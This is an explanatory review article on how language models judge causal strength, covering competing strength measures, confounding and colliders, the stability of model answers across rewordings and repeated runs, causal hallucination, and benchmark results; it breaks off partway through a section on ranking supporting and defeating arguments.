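# How well language models judge causal strength, and how to detect false causal reasoning

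## What does it mean to rate the strength of a cause?

A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing would change another. For example, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer implies that lung cancer would be rarer if fewer people smoked. Medicine, economics and law all rely on such claims. People put causal questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers use them to propose which variables in a study cause which others. A model can answer with a yes or a no, an explanation, or a rating, which is a number for how strong or how likely the causal link is. Judging a rating requires knowing what it should measure, and the usual wording of the question doesn't specify that.

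### Four readings of one number

Suppose someone asks a model, "How strongly does smoking cause lung cancer, from 0 to 100?", and the answer is 90.

The 90 might be the size of the effect, meaning how much more often people get lung cancer because they smoke. In that case, it is far too high. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) cites an estimate that smoking raises the probability of lung cancer by about 0.00083, which is less than a tenth of a point on a scale of 100. Any such figure depends on the period it covers, and a smoker's lifetime risk is much larger than the risk in one year. The paper cites the estimate because nobody takes the small number as a reason to doubt the link.

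The 90 might instead be the chance that the effect follows given the cause, which differs from the difference the cause makes whenever the effect could have happened anyway. In *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2017) describes an assassin who poisons a king's wine while a second assassin waits to shoot the king if he does not drink. The king drinks and dies. Death was nearly certain given the poison, so on this reading the rating should be close to 100, whereas a rating of the difference the poison made should be close to 0.

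The number might instead express confidence that any link exists. For smoking and lung cancer, that confidence should be near 100, regardless of the size of the effect. A large apparent effect can also rest on weak evidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum begin with James Currie, an eighteenth-century ship's surgeon, who described a fever that struck sixteen people and killed two. Currie doused seven patients with cold water, and all seven recovered. If the other nine went without, the recovery rate was 100% with the water and 78% without it, so the treatment looks strong. But even if the water did nothing, there was about a 30% chance that both deaths would be among the untreated nine.

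Finally, the rating might describe how strongly a text asserts a causal link. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a stronger claim than "smoking may play a part in some lung cancers", and a reader can tell this without knowing any medicine. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) separates the causal relations a text expresses or implies from the outcome an action would have. It also distinguishes general claims about smoking from particular ones, such as the claim that smoking caused one patient's cancer. On any of the four readings, a rating of the general claim does not establish whether the particular one is true.

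Experimenters have long mixed these readings. Griffiths and Tenenbaum note that different studies of human judgment have asked participants for the strength of a relationship, its probability, or their confidence in it. Work on language models mixes them too. *CausalBN-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of causal learning, describes one of its tests as an assessment of causal strength. The test asks a model whether one variable affects another, then interprets the probability the model assigns to its answer as confidence that the effect exists. A weak but well-known cause can therefore score higher than a strong one that few people have written about.

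### Causal graphs

Much of the confusion about causes comes from phrases like "linked to", which cover several different relations. A causal graph keeps them apart. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with no loops. A much simplified one for smoking could have these arrows:

- smoking → tar in the lungs → lung cancer
- smoking → lung cancer
- smoking → yellow fingers
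- lung cancer → cough ← common cold

In a causal graph, the direct effect of smoking on lung cancer is the effect along the single arrow from smoking to lung cancer. The total effect also includes the effect through tar. Which effects count as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph leaves out tar, a single arrow represents both routes. Someone who asks whether A directly causes B therefore has to choose the variables first.

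Neither yellow fingers nor lung cancer causes the other, yet people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often because smoking causes both. A correlation produced by a common cause is called confounding. We can distinguish it from causation by imagining an intervention. If everyone scrubbed their fingers clean, the cancer rate would not change. Sprenger gives the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool visits, which rise and fall together with the weather. If the pool closes for repairs, the number of visitors is zero whatever the weather, so it no longer helps predict ice cream sales. In the causal graph, an intervention on a variable deletes the arrows that lead into it and keeps the arrows that lead out of it.

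Cough is a collider, a variable with two or more causes in the graph. In this graph, colds and lung cancer are unrelated in the whole population. Among people who cough, however, those without a cold are more likely to have cancer, because something must have caused the cough. A doctor who studied only coughing patients could conclude that colds protect against cancer. Holding a collider fixed in this way creates a misleading correlation, whereas holding a common cause fixed removes one. A person or model that adjusts for every available variable will therefore sometimes make matters worse.

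### One set of cases, several correct numbers

Take an effect that follows in 60 of 100 cases with the cause and in 20 of 100 cases without it. The simplest measure of strength is the contingency, written ΔP, which is the probability of the effect with the cause present minus its probability with the cause absent:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

(The vertical bar means "given".) *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of theories whose central idea is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. ΔP measures the size of that change.

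Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, objected that ΔP measures how two things vary together and not what the cause can do. Twenty of the hundred cases would have shown the effect anyway, so the cause had no chance to act on them. It could make a difference only in the other 80, and it produced the effect in 40 of those. Cheng's measure, causal power, is the probability that the cause produces the effect when nothing else does:

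causal power = ΔP ÷ (1 − P(effect | no cause)) = 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50

For a cause that prevents its effect, the drop in probability is instead divided by P(effect | no cause), since a drug can relieve headaches only in people who have them.

The formula follows from an assumption about how causes combine, the noisy-OR rule. Let the background produce the effect with probability *w*₀ and the cause produce it with probability *w*₁, each independently of the other. The effect fails to occur only if both fail, so with the cause present

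P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁)

With *w*₀ = 0.2 and *w*₁ = 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, as observed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed that ΔP instead assumes a linear rule, in which the cause adds a constant amount to the effect's probability without the cause, which gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Both rules fit the 200 cases perfectly, but they make different predictions for a population where the effect occurs 60% of the time without the cause. The linear rule predicts that adding the cause will raise the rate to 100%, and noisy-OR predicts 80%.

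The literature has other measures as well. Sprenger compares seven, and several of them give yet another value for the same cases:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the effect given the cause | 60/100 | 0.60 |
| Causal power | 0.40 ÷ 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ΔP | 0.60 − 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rise above the average rate | 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Relative risk | 0.60 ÷ 0.20 | 3 |

The measures can rank causes in opposite orders, so rescaling will not remove the disagreement. In an example from Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 54 of 60 untreated mice express a gene, and all 60 do after an injection. ΔP is only 0.1, but causal power is 1, since the injection worked on every mouse that would not have expressed the gene anyway. The injection is a much weaker cause than the one in the worked case when measured by ΔP, but twice as strong when measured by causal power.

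Sprenger argues for ΔP as the default, partly because it multiplies along a chain. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, each with the 60-and-20 pattern, and A affects C in no other way. C then follows in 44% of cases with A and 28% without, a difference of 0.16, which is exactly 0.4 × 0.4. Causal power does not multiply this way, since it is 0.22 for the whole chain but the product of the links is 0.25. Sprenger's other arguments rest on intuitions about how strength should behave when someone adds further effects to the outcome, and readers who don't share those intuitions can reject the arguments. The choice seems to depend on the use. A health service that wants to know how many cases a measure would avert in its own population needs ΔP. Someone applying a result to a population with a different background rate does better with causal power, provided the causes act independently. A test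 of language models has to state its standard in the question, because a rating of 50 in the worked case is exactly right by causal power but ten points too high by ΔP.

Neither ΔP nor causal power is a reliable measure of causal strength when there is confounding. Cheng's derivation assumes that the other causes of the effect occur just as often with the candidate cause as without it. Suppose instead that the candidate does nothing, and that a hidden factor, which always produces the effect, is present in 60% of the cases with the candidate and 20% of those without. The counts are the same as before, so ΔP is still 0.4 and causal power is still 0.5, even though the true effect is zero. Cheng gives the example of breast-feeding mothers being more absent-minded than others. They may also sleep less because they get up at night, and lack of sleep would produce the difference on its own. Randomly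 assigning the cause protects against such confounding, which a table of counts alone cannot rule out.

A ΔP of zero can also leave it unclear whether the cause has an effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task it sets for models with a table in which an effect follows in 40 of 100 cases both with and without the cause. Those data give no sign of an effect. But Cheng describes an allergy test in which the doctor scratched her skin, put a food on each scratch, and saw hives at every spot. Cheng turned out to be allergic to the scratching, so the hives would have appeared with or without the food. ΔP was therefore zero, and causal power was zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The right answer was "cannot tell", which a rating from 0 to 100 cannot express.

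When the cause and effect are quantities rather than events, the usual measure of strength is a linear coefficient, which is the change in the effect, in its own units, for each additional unit of the cause. Coefficients multiply along each causal path, and the total effect is the sum over all paths. If one unit of smoking adds 0.5 units of tar, each unit of tar adds 0.4 to an index of lung damage, and smoking adds another 0.3 directly, then the total effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A rating of 0.3 would be right for the direct effect, and 0.5 for the total effect. The same causal relationship also has different coefficients in different units. For example, the coefficient per pack of twenty cigarettes is twenty times the coefficient per cigarette.

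### Accuracy, stability and coherence

A rating is accurate if it is close to the true value, but we can check this only if a true value exists and somebody knows it, which is often not the case. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models short stories in which either of two independent causes could produce the same effect, and asked for probabilities from 0 to 100. The stories did not state how common or how strong the causes were, so there was no correct answer.

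In such a setting, we can only test whether a model's answers agree with each other. A model is stable if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and coherent if its answers to different questions could all be true together. A model that puts the probability of the effect at 60% with the cause, 20% without it and 70% overall is incoherent whatever the facts are, because the overall rate has to lie between the other two. Dettki and colleagues tested a looser kind of coherence by looking for one set of numbers (a strength for each cause and a background rate) that would reproduce each model's answers to eleven questions about the same graph under the noisy-OR rule.

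None of these properties guarantees another. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gave models causal graphs with the arrows already drawn and asked for the linear coefficients, 25 times per graph, with the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. On one graph, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was consistently wrong, with a distance from the reference coefficients of 2.01 on every run, to two decimal places. GPT-5.4's distance varied from run to run but averaged 0.88.

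Conversely, a model can be right on average but inconsistent. Suppose the true ΔP is 0.40 and a model, asked four times for ΔP on a scale of 100, answers 10, 70, 20 and 60. The average, 40, is exactly right, but each answer is off by at least 20 points. Averaging many answers would reduce this model's error, but it wouldn't help with a model that answers 75 every time.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction among factual errors in general. It reserves "confabulation" for a wrong answer that persists no matter what is changed when the question is asked, and "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly in the same or an equivalent form. Tests of whether an answer is stable, such as rewording the question, can therefore expose semantic illusions but not confabulations.

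The most frequent answer is also not always the best one. In an example from *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), the graph is Q → G ← O, and the task is to name a set of variables to hold fixed so that Q and O stay unrelated. G is a collider, so any set that avoids G and its effects is correct. Three responses gave three different correct sets and two gave G, so a vote would have chosen G.

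### Causal hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for fluent output that lacks support. *LAAF* (2026) defines this as having no support in the model's input, the documents it has retrieved, or the world. A causal hallucination asserts a causal link, direction or mechanism that the text, the data or the facts do not support. Whether a claim counts as one can depend on which of these three is the standard. A model that reports Currie's belief in cold water as a treatment for fevers is faithful to his text, but if it asserts from his seven patients that cold water cures fevers, the data do not support its claim.

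*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a tendency to assume that two events in a text are causally related whether or not they are. Its Causal Hallucination Rate is a model's accuracy on causally related pairs minus its accuracy on unrelated pairs, so a model that answers yes to everything scores 100 − 0 = 100. The rate measures bias towards answering yes, which is not quite the same as the number of false links. A model that guessed at random would score about 0 but still assert a link in half of the unrelated pairs. Zhao and colleagues' survey describes the opposite fault, causal neglect, in which a model does not infer a cause even though the passage contains enough evidence for one.

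An invented link is the clearest form of causal hallucination. In the smoking graph, an example is the claim that colds cause lung cancer. A reversed link connects the right pair of variables in the wrong direction, as in the claim that lung cancer leads people to smoke.

Calling an indirect link direct is a subtler error, because the cause does influence the effect. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi et al., 2026) gives the example of the chain viral exposure → infection → positive test, in which exposure leads to a positive test only by causing infection. An arrow straight from exposure to the test would imply that exposed people could test positive even if a vaccine had blocked the infection. The 12 models in the study made both this error and the reversal error more often than they drew arrows between other pairs of variables that had no direct link.

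The yellow-fingers mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause. Unlike an invented link, the correlation is really in the data, so a model can cite true figures to support a false conclusion. The correlation may come from a common cause, or from a collider that someone has unknowingly held fixed, as in the study of coughing patients.

In the last form, a model reaches a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. It may conclude, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer because people with yellow fingers often fall ill. *RAudit* (2026), an audit of written-out model reasoning, found models that supported claims about an intervention with "historical trends", even where the case described a randomized trial that would have been enough by itself. Other responses gave only the verdict "VALID", with no reasoning to check. An evaluation that scores only the final answer would give the yellow-fingers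 argument full marks. Zhao and colleagues point out that evaluations often work this way, partly because the reasoning steps are hard to grade automatically.

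## Does a model give the same causal judgment when asked again or in other words?

If a model's rating of a cause changes every time someone asks for it, at least some of the answers must be wrong, because the strength of the cause has stayed the same. Part of the variation comes from how language models produce text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Raising the temperature setting makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

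Other variation comes from the question. Some changes to a question should leave the answer alone, and others should change it in a predictable way:

| What changes | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with random sampling | It stays the same |
| Nothing, at temperature zero | It stays the same, word for word |
| The wording (a paraphrase) | It stays the same |
| Active to passive: "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" | It stays the same |
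| The direction: "Does A cause B?" to "Does B cause A?" | A yes usually becomes a no |
| The units, such as grams to kilograms | A coefficient changes by a known factor, or not at all |

Text unrelated to the question can shift answers too, which is why Dettki and colleagues added some to their prompts.

### Asking for the same coefficients 25 times

Yamaoka and colleagues provide the most detailed data on repeated questions. They took seven causal graphs with 4 to 13 variables from the scientific literature, on subjects ranging from credit card spending to algal blooms in lakes. As the correct answers, they used the linear coefficients that earlier researchers had estimated for every arrow. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. They switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning because a temperature of zero was available only in that mode, so its results may understate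 its ability.

A program split each graph into separate questions, one for each variable that has causes, and never gave the models a whole graph. If A and B cause C, and C causes D, one question was to write an equation for C in terms of A and B, and another was to write one for D in terms of C. Each question described the variables, their units and their possible ranges. If the proposed equation could produce a value outside the allowed range, the program reported the problem to the model and repeated the question.

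In the credit card graph, for example, age and home ownership are the direct causes of income, measured in units of $10,000. One response was:

Income = −10 + 1.5 × Age + 8 × Owner

Each year of age therefore adds $15,000, so a 60-year-old would earn $600,000 more than a 20-year-old. The model's explanation included the claim that this rate of growth is plausible. The range check can't catch the mistake because it allows incomes of up to $5 million. In the same explanation, the basis for the $80,000 home ownership effect was that owning a home indicates wealth, which is a reason to expect home ownership to correlate with income, but not to raise it.

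If error is measured by subtracting the true coefficients from the model's, the result depends on the units, and one large coefficient can outweigh all the others. Yamaoka and colleagues therefore concentrated on two other measures, M3 and M4, which cover only the variables with more than one cause.

M3 compares proportions. For each such variable, it rescales the model's coefficients and the true coefficients so that the squares in each set add up to 1, then measures the distance between the two sets. Suppose the true coefficients are 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8. A model that answers 4 and 3 gets 0.8 and 0.6, a distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. A model that answers 30 and 40 gets a distance of zero, although its coefficients are ten times too large. If every sign is wrong but the proportions are right, the distance is 2. M3 for a whole graph is the square root of the sum of the squared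 distances, so graphs with more variables tend to have higher values.

M4 counts the variables whose causes the model ordered correctly, from lowest coefficient to highest. It is a count, not a percentage, so it can't be compared between graphs either.

The table gives the average M3 over 25 runs with its 95% confidence interval. Lower is better.

| Graph | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
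|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Algal blooms | no usable equation | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |
| Soil liquefaction | 2.01 ± 0.00 | 1.27 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.02 |
| Cachexia (a wasting syndrome) | 1.04 ± 0.00 | 1.35 ± 0.07 | 1.07 ± 0.11 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| Credit cards | 2.05 ± 0.00 | 1.55 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.23 | 1.96 ± 0.08 |
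| Stocks | 1.59 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 0.94 or 1.18 |
| Vocabulary | 2.56 ± 0.00 | 2.27 ± 0.04 | 2.04 ± 0.05 | 1.76 ± 0.07 |

(Yamaoka and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-5.4 on the stocks graph.)

These results are much better than guessing. All four models had an M3 between 1 and about 2, while coefficients with random signs and proportions would give about 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each had the lowest M3 on three graphs. On M4, GPT-5.4 was best on four graphs and Gemini on three, counting ties. M4 averaged as much as 7.5 on the credit card graph, so at least eight variables there have several causes.

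The models estimated the sizes of the coefficients less well. On the food security graph, GPT-5.4 had an M3 of only 0.11, but the plain distance between its coefficients and the true ones was 22.6, hardly better than the 22.7 to 22.9 of the other models. M3 also leaves out arrows into variables with a single cause, where only the sign can be wrong after rescaling. When these arrows are included, Llama 3.3 70B's error on the same graph rises from 0.40 to 2.04, which is exactly what one wrong sign would add. A model that scored well on M3 could badly mislead a user who wanted to know how much a policy would change food security.

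At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave practically the same coefficients in every run on all the graphs it completed, while the three larger models varied. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty of the average, and single runs varied more. For Gemini on the credit card graph, an interval of ±0.23 over 25 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.55, which is more than half of its average error. On the food security graph, Gemini's M4 averaged 0.50, so it ranked the causes correctly in about half of its runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 24 of 25.

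Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that the providers' hardware or software may be responsible. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that can change everything after it. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because both Llama models ran through the same provider and only the larger one varied much.

The steadier model was usually less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest M3 on five of the six graphs it completed and failed to write usable equations for the seventh.

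### Changed units, extra information and false arrows

In the cachexia graph, Yamaoka and colleagues changed the concentrations from micromolar to nanomolar. When cause and effect are both concentrations, this should not affect the coefficient, since both sides of the equation grow by the same factor of 1,000. But GPT-5.4's coefficients changed with the unit, and their plain distance from the true ones fell from 17.0 to 8.1. Llama 3.1 8B's distance rose slightly, from 16.5 to 17.2, and the changes for the other two models were small compared with their variation between runs. GPT-5.4 may have improved because the smaller unit allows more precise numbers in the text. The test used a single graph, so it can't show how often a change of unit has this effect.

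Adding true information did not reliably help either. In one experiment, the question about each variable also listed the arrows among its causes. In theory, this doesn't change the direct effects, but performance got worse in most cases. For instance, Gemini's M4 fell from 0.50 to 0.08 on the food security graph, although it improved on the cachexia graph.

The researchers also added one false arrow at a time to the credit card graph, such as an arrow from home ownership to monthly spending. M3 rose for three of the four models in every version, with Gemini's going from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99. A model with good knowledge of the subject would have given the false arrow a coefficient near zero and left the other coefficients unchanged. This matters because people who draw causal graphs often get an arrow wrong, and models tend to supply a coefficient when asked for one.

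GPT-5.4 appeared to improve, with its M3 falling from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.02 in three of the four versions. The false arrows alone can't explain this. Each arrow changes only the question about the variable it points to, and that variable was different in each of the three versions. If the arrows were the only cause, each of the three variables would have to account for more than 70% of the original squared error, which is impossible because their shares can't total more than 100%. At least some of the improvement must therefore have come from questions whose wording had not changed. Unless something else in the set-up differed, GPT-5.4 answered identical questions differently in different batches, and by much more than the ±0.08 within the original batch suggests. Repeating a question 25 times in one batch may therefore underestimate how much the answers vary.

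Models do far better when the effect size is in the question. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tested whether they could calculate an E-value, which is how strongly a hidden common cause would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an observed association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

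The prompts did not include the E-value formula. For smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, with a ratio of 2.132, the E-value is 3.686. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got this and two other smoking examples right, and DeepSeek was off by at most 0.23. So arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle in the coefficient tests, where the models had to supply the effect sizes themselves.

### Active, passive and reversed questions

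Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of units. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, started with 276 pairs of causes and effects from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, to write chains of steps between each cause and its effect, such as climate change → excessive rainfall → flooding. This produced 83,688 links. The models then answered four questions about the links in their chains:

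- Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?
- Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?
- Does flooding cause excessive rainfall?
- Is excessive rainfall caused by flooding?

Allein and colleagues measured disagreement between the active and passive versions in two ways. The Hamming distance is the share of all links that get different answers in the two versions. The Jaccard dissimilarity is the same share, but counts only links that get a yes in at least one version. Suppose a model answers yes to eight of ten links in the active version and to all but one of the same eight in the passive. The Hamming distance is 1/10 = 0.1, and the Jaccard dissimilarity is 1/8 = 0.125. If it instead answers yes to two links in the active version and to only one of them in the passive, the Hamming distance is still 0.1, but the Jaccard dissimilarity is 1/2 = 0.5.

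Both measures were between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in their original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. Coin-toss answers would score about 0.5 on the Hamming distance and 0.67 on the Jaccard dissimilarity, so the answers about reversed links were far from stable, though not random.

Allein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to word order. Causes usually come before effects in a text, and a model may have learned to rely on that order. The models may instead have been less confident about reversed links, so that any small change could change the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each model answered each question only once. Some of the disagreement might have appeared even with identical wording.

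The models also said yes to about half of the reversed links. Many of these answers must be wrong, but not all of them, because some causes run in both directions. Warming melts ice, and melting ice causes more warming by exposing darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. A causal graph can represent such a feedback loop only if it treats the same variable at different times as separate variables. Some phrases were also vague enough to make both directions true. Air pollution harms trees, but "harm to trees" can also cause "pollution" if soil from cleared land washes into rivers. People found these judgments difficult too. When ten students assessed 36 of the chains, their agreement on whether every link was causal was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

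### Counting the yes answers

Asking a model the same causal question in many wordings gives a score instead of a single yes or no. In *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases*, Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad (2026) have a model write several paraphrases of a question such as "Is obesity a cause of diabetes?" and then answer each with yes or no. The share of yes answers is the score for that direction. They score the opposite direction separately, with its own questions, and collect the scores for all pairs of variables in what they call a consistency matrix.

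Here is an invented example with ten paraphrases per question. Each row is a possible cause, and each column is a possible effect.

| | Inactivity | Obesity | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inactivity** | – | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| **Obesity** | 0.7 | – | 1.0 |
| **Diabetes** | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |

The model agreed with all ten versions of the claim that inactivity causes obesity, and with seven versions of the reverse. The method draws an arrow in the direction with the higher score, or a line without a direction if the scores are equal. The resulting order is inactivity, obesity, diabetes.

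The name of the matrix is a little misleading, since a score of 0 is as consistent as a score of 1. The model gave the same answer every time in both cases, and the least consistent score is 0.5. High scores in both directions can mean that the variables affect each other, or that the model answers yes to most questions. The matrix also doesn't show which effects are direct. The example has an arrow from inactivity to diabetes, but Baldo and colleagues describe that effect as running entirely through obesity. They therefore use the matrix only to work out which variables come earlier in the causal order.

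They tested the paraphrase method on 12 causal graphs, mostly from epidemiology and public health, using gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.1. On seven of the graphs, the method made the fewest ordering errors of any method compared. Several competing methods inferred the order from 1,000 simulated data points, generated under conditions that suited them. When the data suited them less well, the paraphrase method made the fewest errors on eight graphs. Higher temperatures led to more errors.

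Baldo and colleagues also prove that the method's results will include the true order if, for every pair, the true direction scores at least as high as the reverse. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase would not meet this condition, because it concerns accuracy as well as stability.

### Other changes to the prompt

An earlier benchmark, *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (CaLM; Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), varied the whole style of the prompt. It tested 28 models on a wide range of causal tasks with nine kinds of prompt. Some contained only the question, while others added solved examples or an instruction to think step by step. CaLM measures volatility as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across these prompts. GPT-4 had an average accuracy of 56.8% and an average standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was 75.4% with solved examples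 that included the reasoning and 60.0% with three examples that did not.

These numbers are weak evidence about paraphrases, because a solved example gives the model new information. CaLM's robustness test comes closer to asking the same question again. After its first answer, the model was told either to ignore that answer or that it was wrong, even if it was right, and was then asked the question again. GPT-4 kept its answer 83.7% of the time and Claude 2 67.5%. Baichuan1 7B, a much weaker model with an average accuracy of 30.8%, kept its answer 83.1% of the time. On the hardest tasks, some models kept their answer 100% of the time because they failed in the same way both times.

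GPT-4 is now several generations old, and recent work on paraphrases is mostly about subjects other than causal judgment. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies that reworded political statements and questions about values. Larger models generally answered more consistently, but in the survey of values, paraphrasing the questions or reordering the answer options still affected every model's answers. If the same is true of causal questions, newer models should be more consistent than GPT-4 but still sensitive to wording.

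*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether some styles of wording are more reliable than others in prompts that ask models to grade text. It compared 50 prompts on features such as length, sentence structure and choice of verb, and found that none of these features explained how well different models agreed any better than a random grouping of the prompts did. Averaging over several wordings may therefore be safer than searching for the best one, at least until someone finds a pattern for causal questions.

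Some rewordings also change what the question asks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presents models with the same situation in two forms. In the academic form, the model is given a statistic, such as a 40% reduction in report-writing time, and asked whether it demonstrates causation. In the practical form, a manager asks for help introducing generative AI at a company, and no statistic is given. Another model scores each response from 0 (treats a correlation as causal without reservation) to 3 (discusses what a control group or an intervention would show). A lower score on the practical form could result from a tendency to be helpful, but it could also result from the missing statistic.

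A model can pass every paraphrase test by answering yes to everything. Detecting this requires pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers. *CausalFlip* (2026) consists of such pairs, built from sets of three events whose causal graph contains a common cause, a chain or a collider. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed a single word in causal problems so that the correct answer changed, and found that people and models failed on similar items. The models' errors were also very similar to each other, so a second model would often make the same mistake.

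## Can a model rank what strengthens or weakens a causal claim?

A model that can't put a reliable number on a cause might still know which facts should push the number up or down. Many causal claims are defeasible, meaning that the cause usually brings about the effect but further facts can strengthen or weaken the link. Facts that strengthen it are supporters, and facts that weaken it are defeaters. Suppose a football team receives a lot of funding, and someone claims that this will make it win the league within a few years. Here are four further facts, from the most damaging to the most helpful:

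- A (strong defeater): corrupt officials waste the money.
- B (weak defeater): the team's best striker misses half a season.
- C (weak supporter): the club spends some of the money on a better training pitch.
- D (strong supporter): the club spends the money on excellent coaches and players.

Whether a fact is a defeater can depend on how causal strength is defined. Suppose the team has a 30% chance of winning with the funding and a 10% chance without it. If officials waste the money, the 30% drops to 10%, and ΔP falls from 0.20 to zero. The striker's injury might lower both chances by five percentage points, to 25% and 5%, but ΔP would stay at 0.20. The injury weakens the claim only if strength means the chance of the effect given the cause.

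### The δ-CAUSAL dataset and automatic scores

*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) introduced δ-CAUSAL, a dataset of such claims. Facts A and D come from an example in its instructions. The dataset has 8,080 cause-effect pairs from ten areas, such as health, politics and sport, with 11,245 supporters and the same number of defeaters. Paid online workers wrote them. Each effect had to come months to centuries after its cause, because a short interval leaves little time for anything to intervene.

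The instructions describe a defeater as an event after which the effect no longer holds or becomes weaker, so the striker's injury would count. Some arguments would matter only if they were true. For example, one sample defeater for the claim that smoking led to a man's heart disease is that nicotine soothes the heart. The labels show whether an argument strengthens or weakens the claim, but not by how much.

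Three specialists judged 92.7% of the supporters and 94.5% of the defeaters in a sample to be valid. They judged 88.2% of GPT-3.5's supporters and 83.8% of its defeaters to be valid. Sometimes the model had denied the effect instead of giving a reason to doubt it.

Cui and colleagues also used the dataset to test automatic scores of causal strength, which take short descriptions of two events and return a number. The CEQ score, from *e-CARE* (2022), a dataset of causal explanations, relies on how often words from the cause and words from the effect occur together in a large collection of web pages. ROCK borrows ideas from statistical causal inference. CESAR, the researchers' own score, uses the language model BERT to measure the association between each word of the cause and each word of the effect:

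strength = sum over all word pairs of (weight × association)

A good score should rise when you add a supporter to the cause and fall when you add a defeater. CESAR learns to give more weight to word pairs that suggest a causal link, and its weights add up to 1. The survey *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) gives the example of "CO₂" and "warming".

| Score | Rises with a supporter | Falls with a defeater |
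|---|---|---|
| CEQ | 83.1% | 17.5% |
| ROCK | 32.5% | 68.6% |
| CESAR | 84.6% | 75.8% |

CEQ rose for 83.1% of the supporters and 82.5% of the defeaters, so it hardly distinguished between them. ROCK tended to fall instead, about as often with supporters as with defeaters.

CESAR did much better, but its scores are not probabilities. It gives "Fire starts" a strength of 0.72 as a cause of "House burns", and "Fire does not start" a strength of 0.25. The researchers trained it toward targets of 0.7 for a causal pair, 1.0 for the same pair with an explanation, 0.2 for the pair with the opposite of that explanation, and 0 for an unrelated pair. The scale depends on those chosen targets, so the order of two scores is more informative than the difference between them.

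### Writing arguments and then ranking them

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuance Matters*, tested whether language models can judge the force of an argument as well as its direction. They used 1,970 cause-effect pairs from δ-CAUSAL and 21 models, none newer than 2024. For each pair, the experiment had four steps:

1. The model received the cause, the effect, and one supporter and one defeater from the dataset.
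2. It wrote two weaker and two stronger versions of each. This gave five supporters and five defeaters with an intended order.
3. The same model received all ten arguments in mixed order and ranked them, from the one that weakened the claim most to the one that strengthened it most.
4. A program compared the ranking with the intended order.

Cui and colleagues call a match between the two orders causal epistemic consistency. It is a kind of coherence, not accuracy.

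They measured the match with Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of arguments:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and random orders average 0. The cross-group position score considers only pairs made up of one supporter and one defeater:

position score = 1 − (pairs with the supporter on the wrong side of the defeater ÷ all such pairs)

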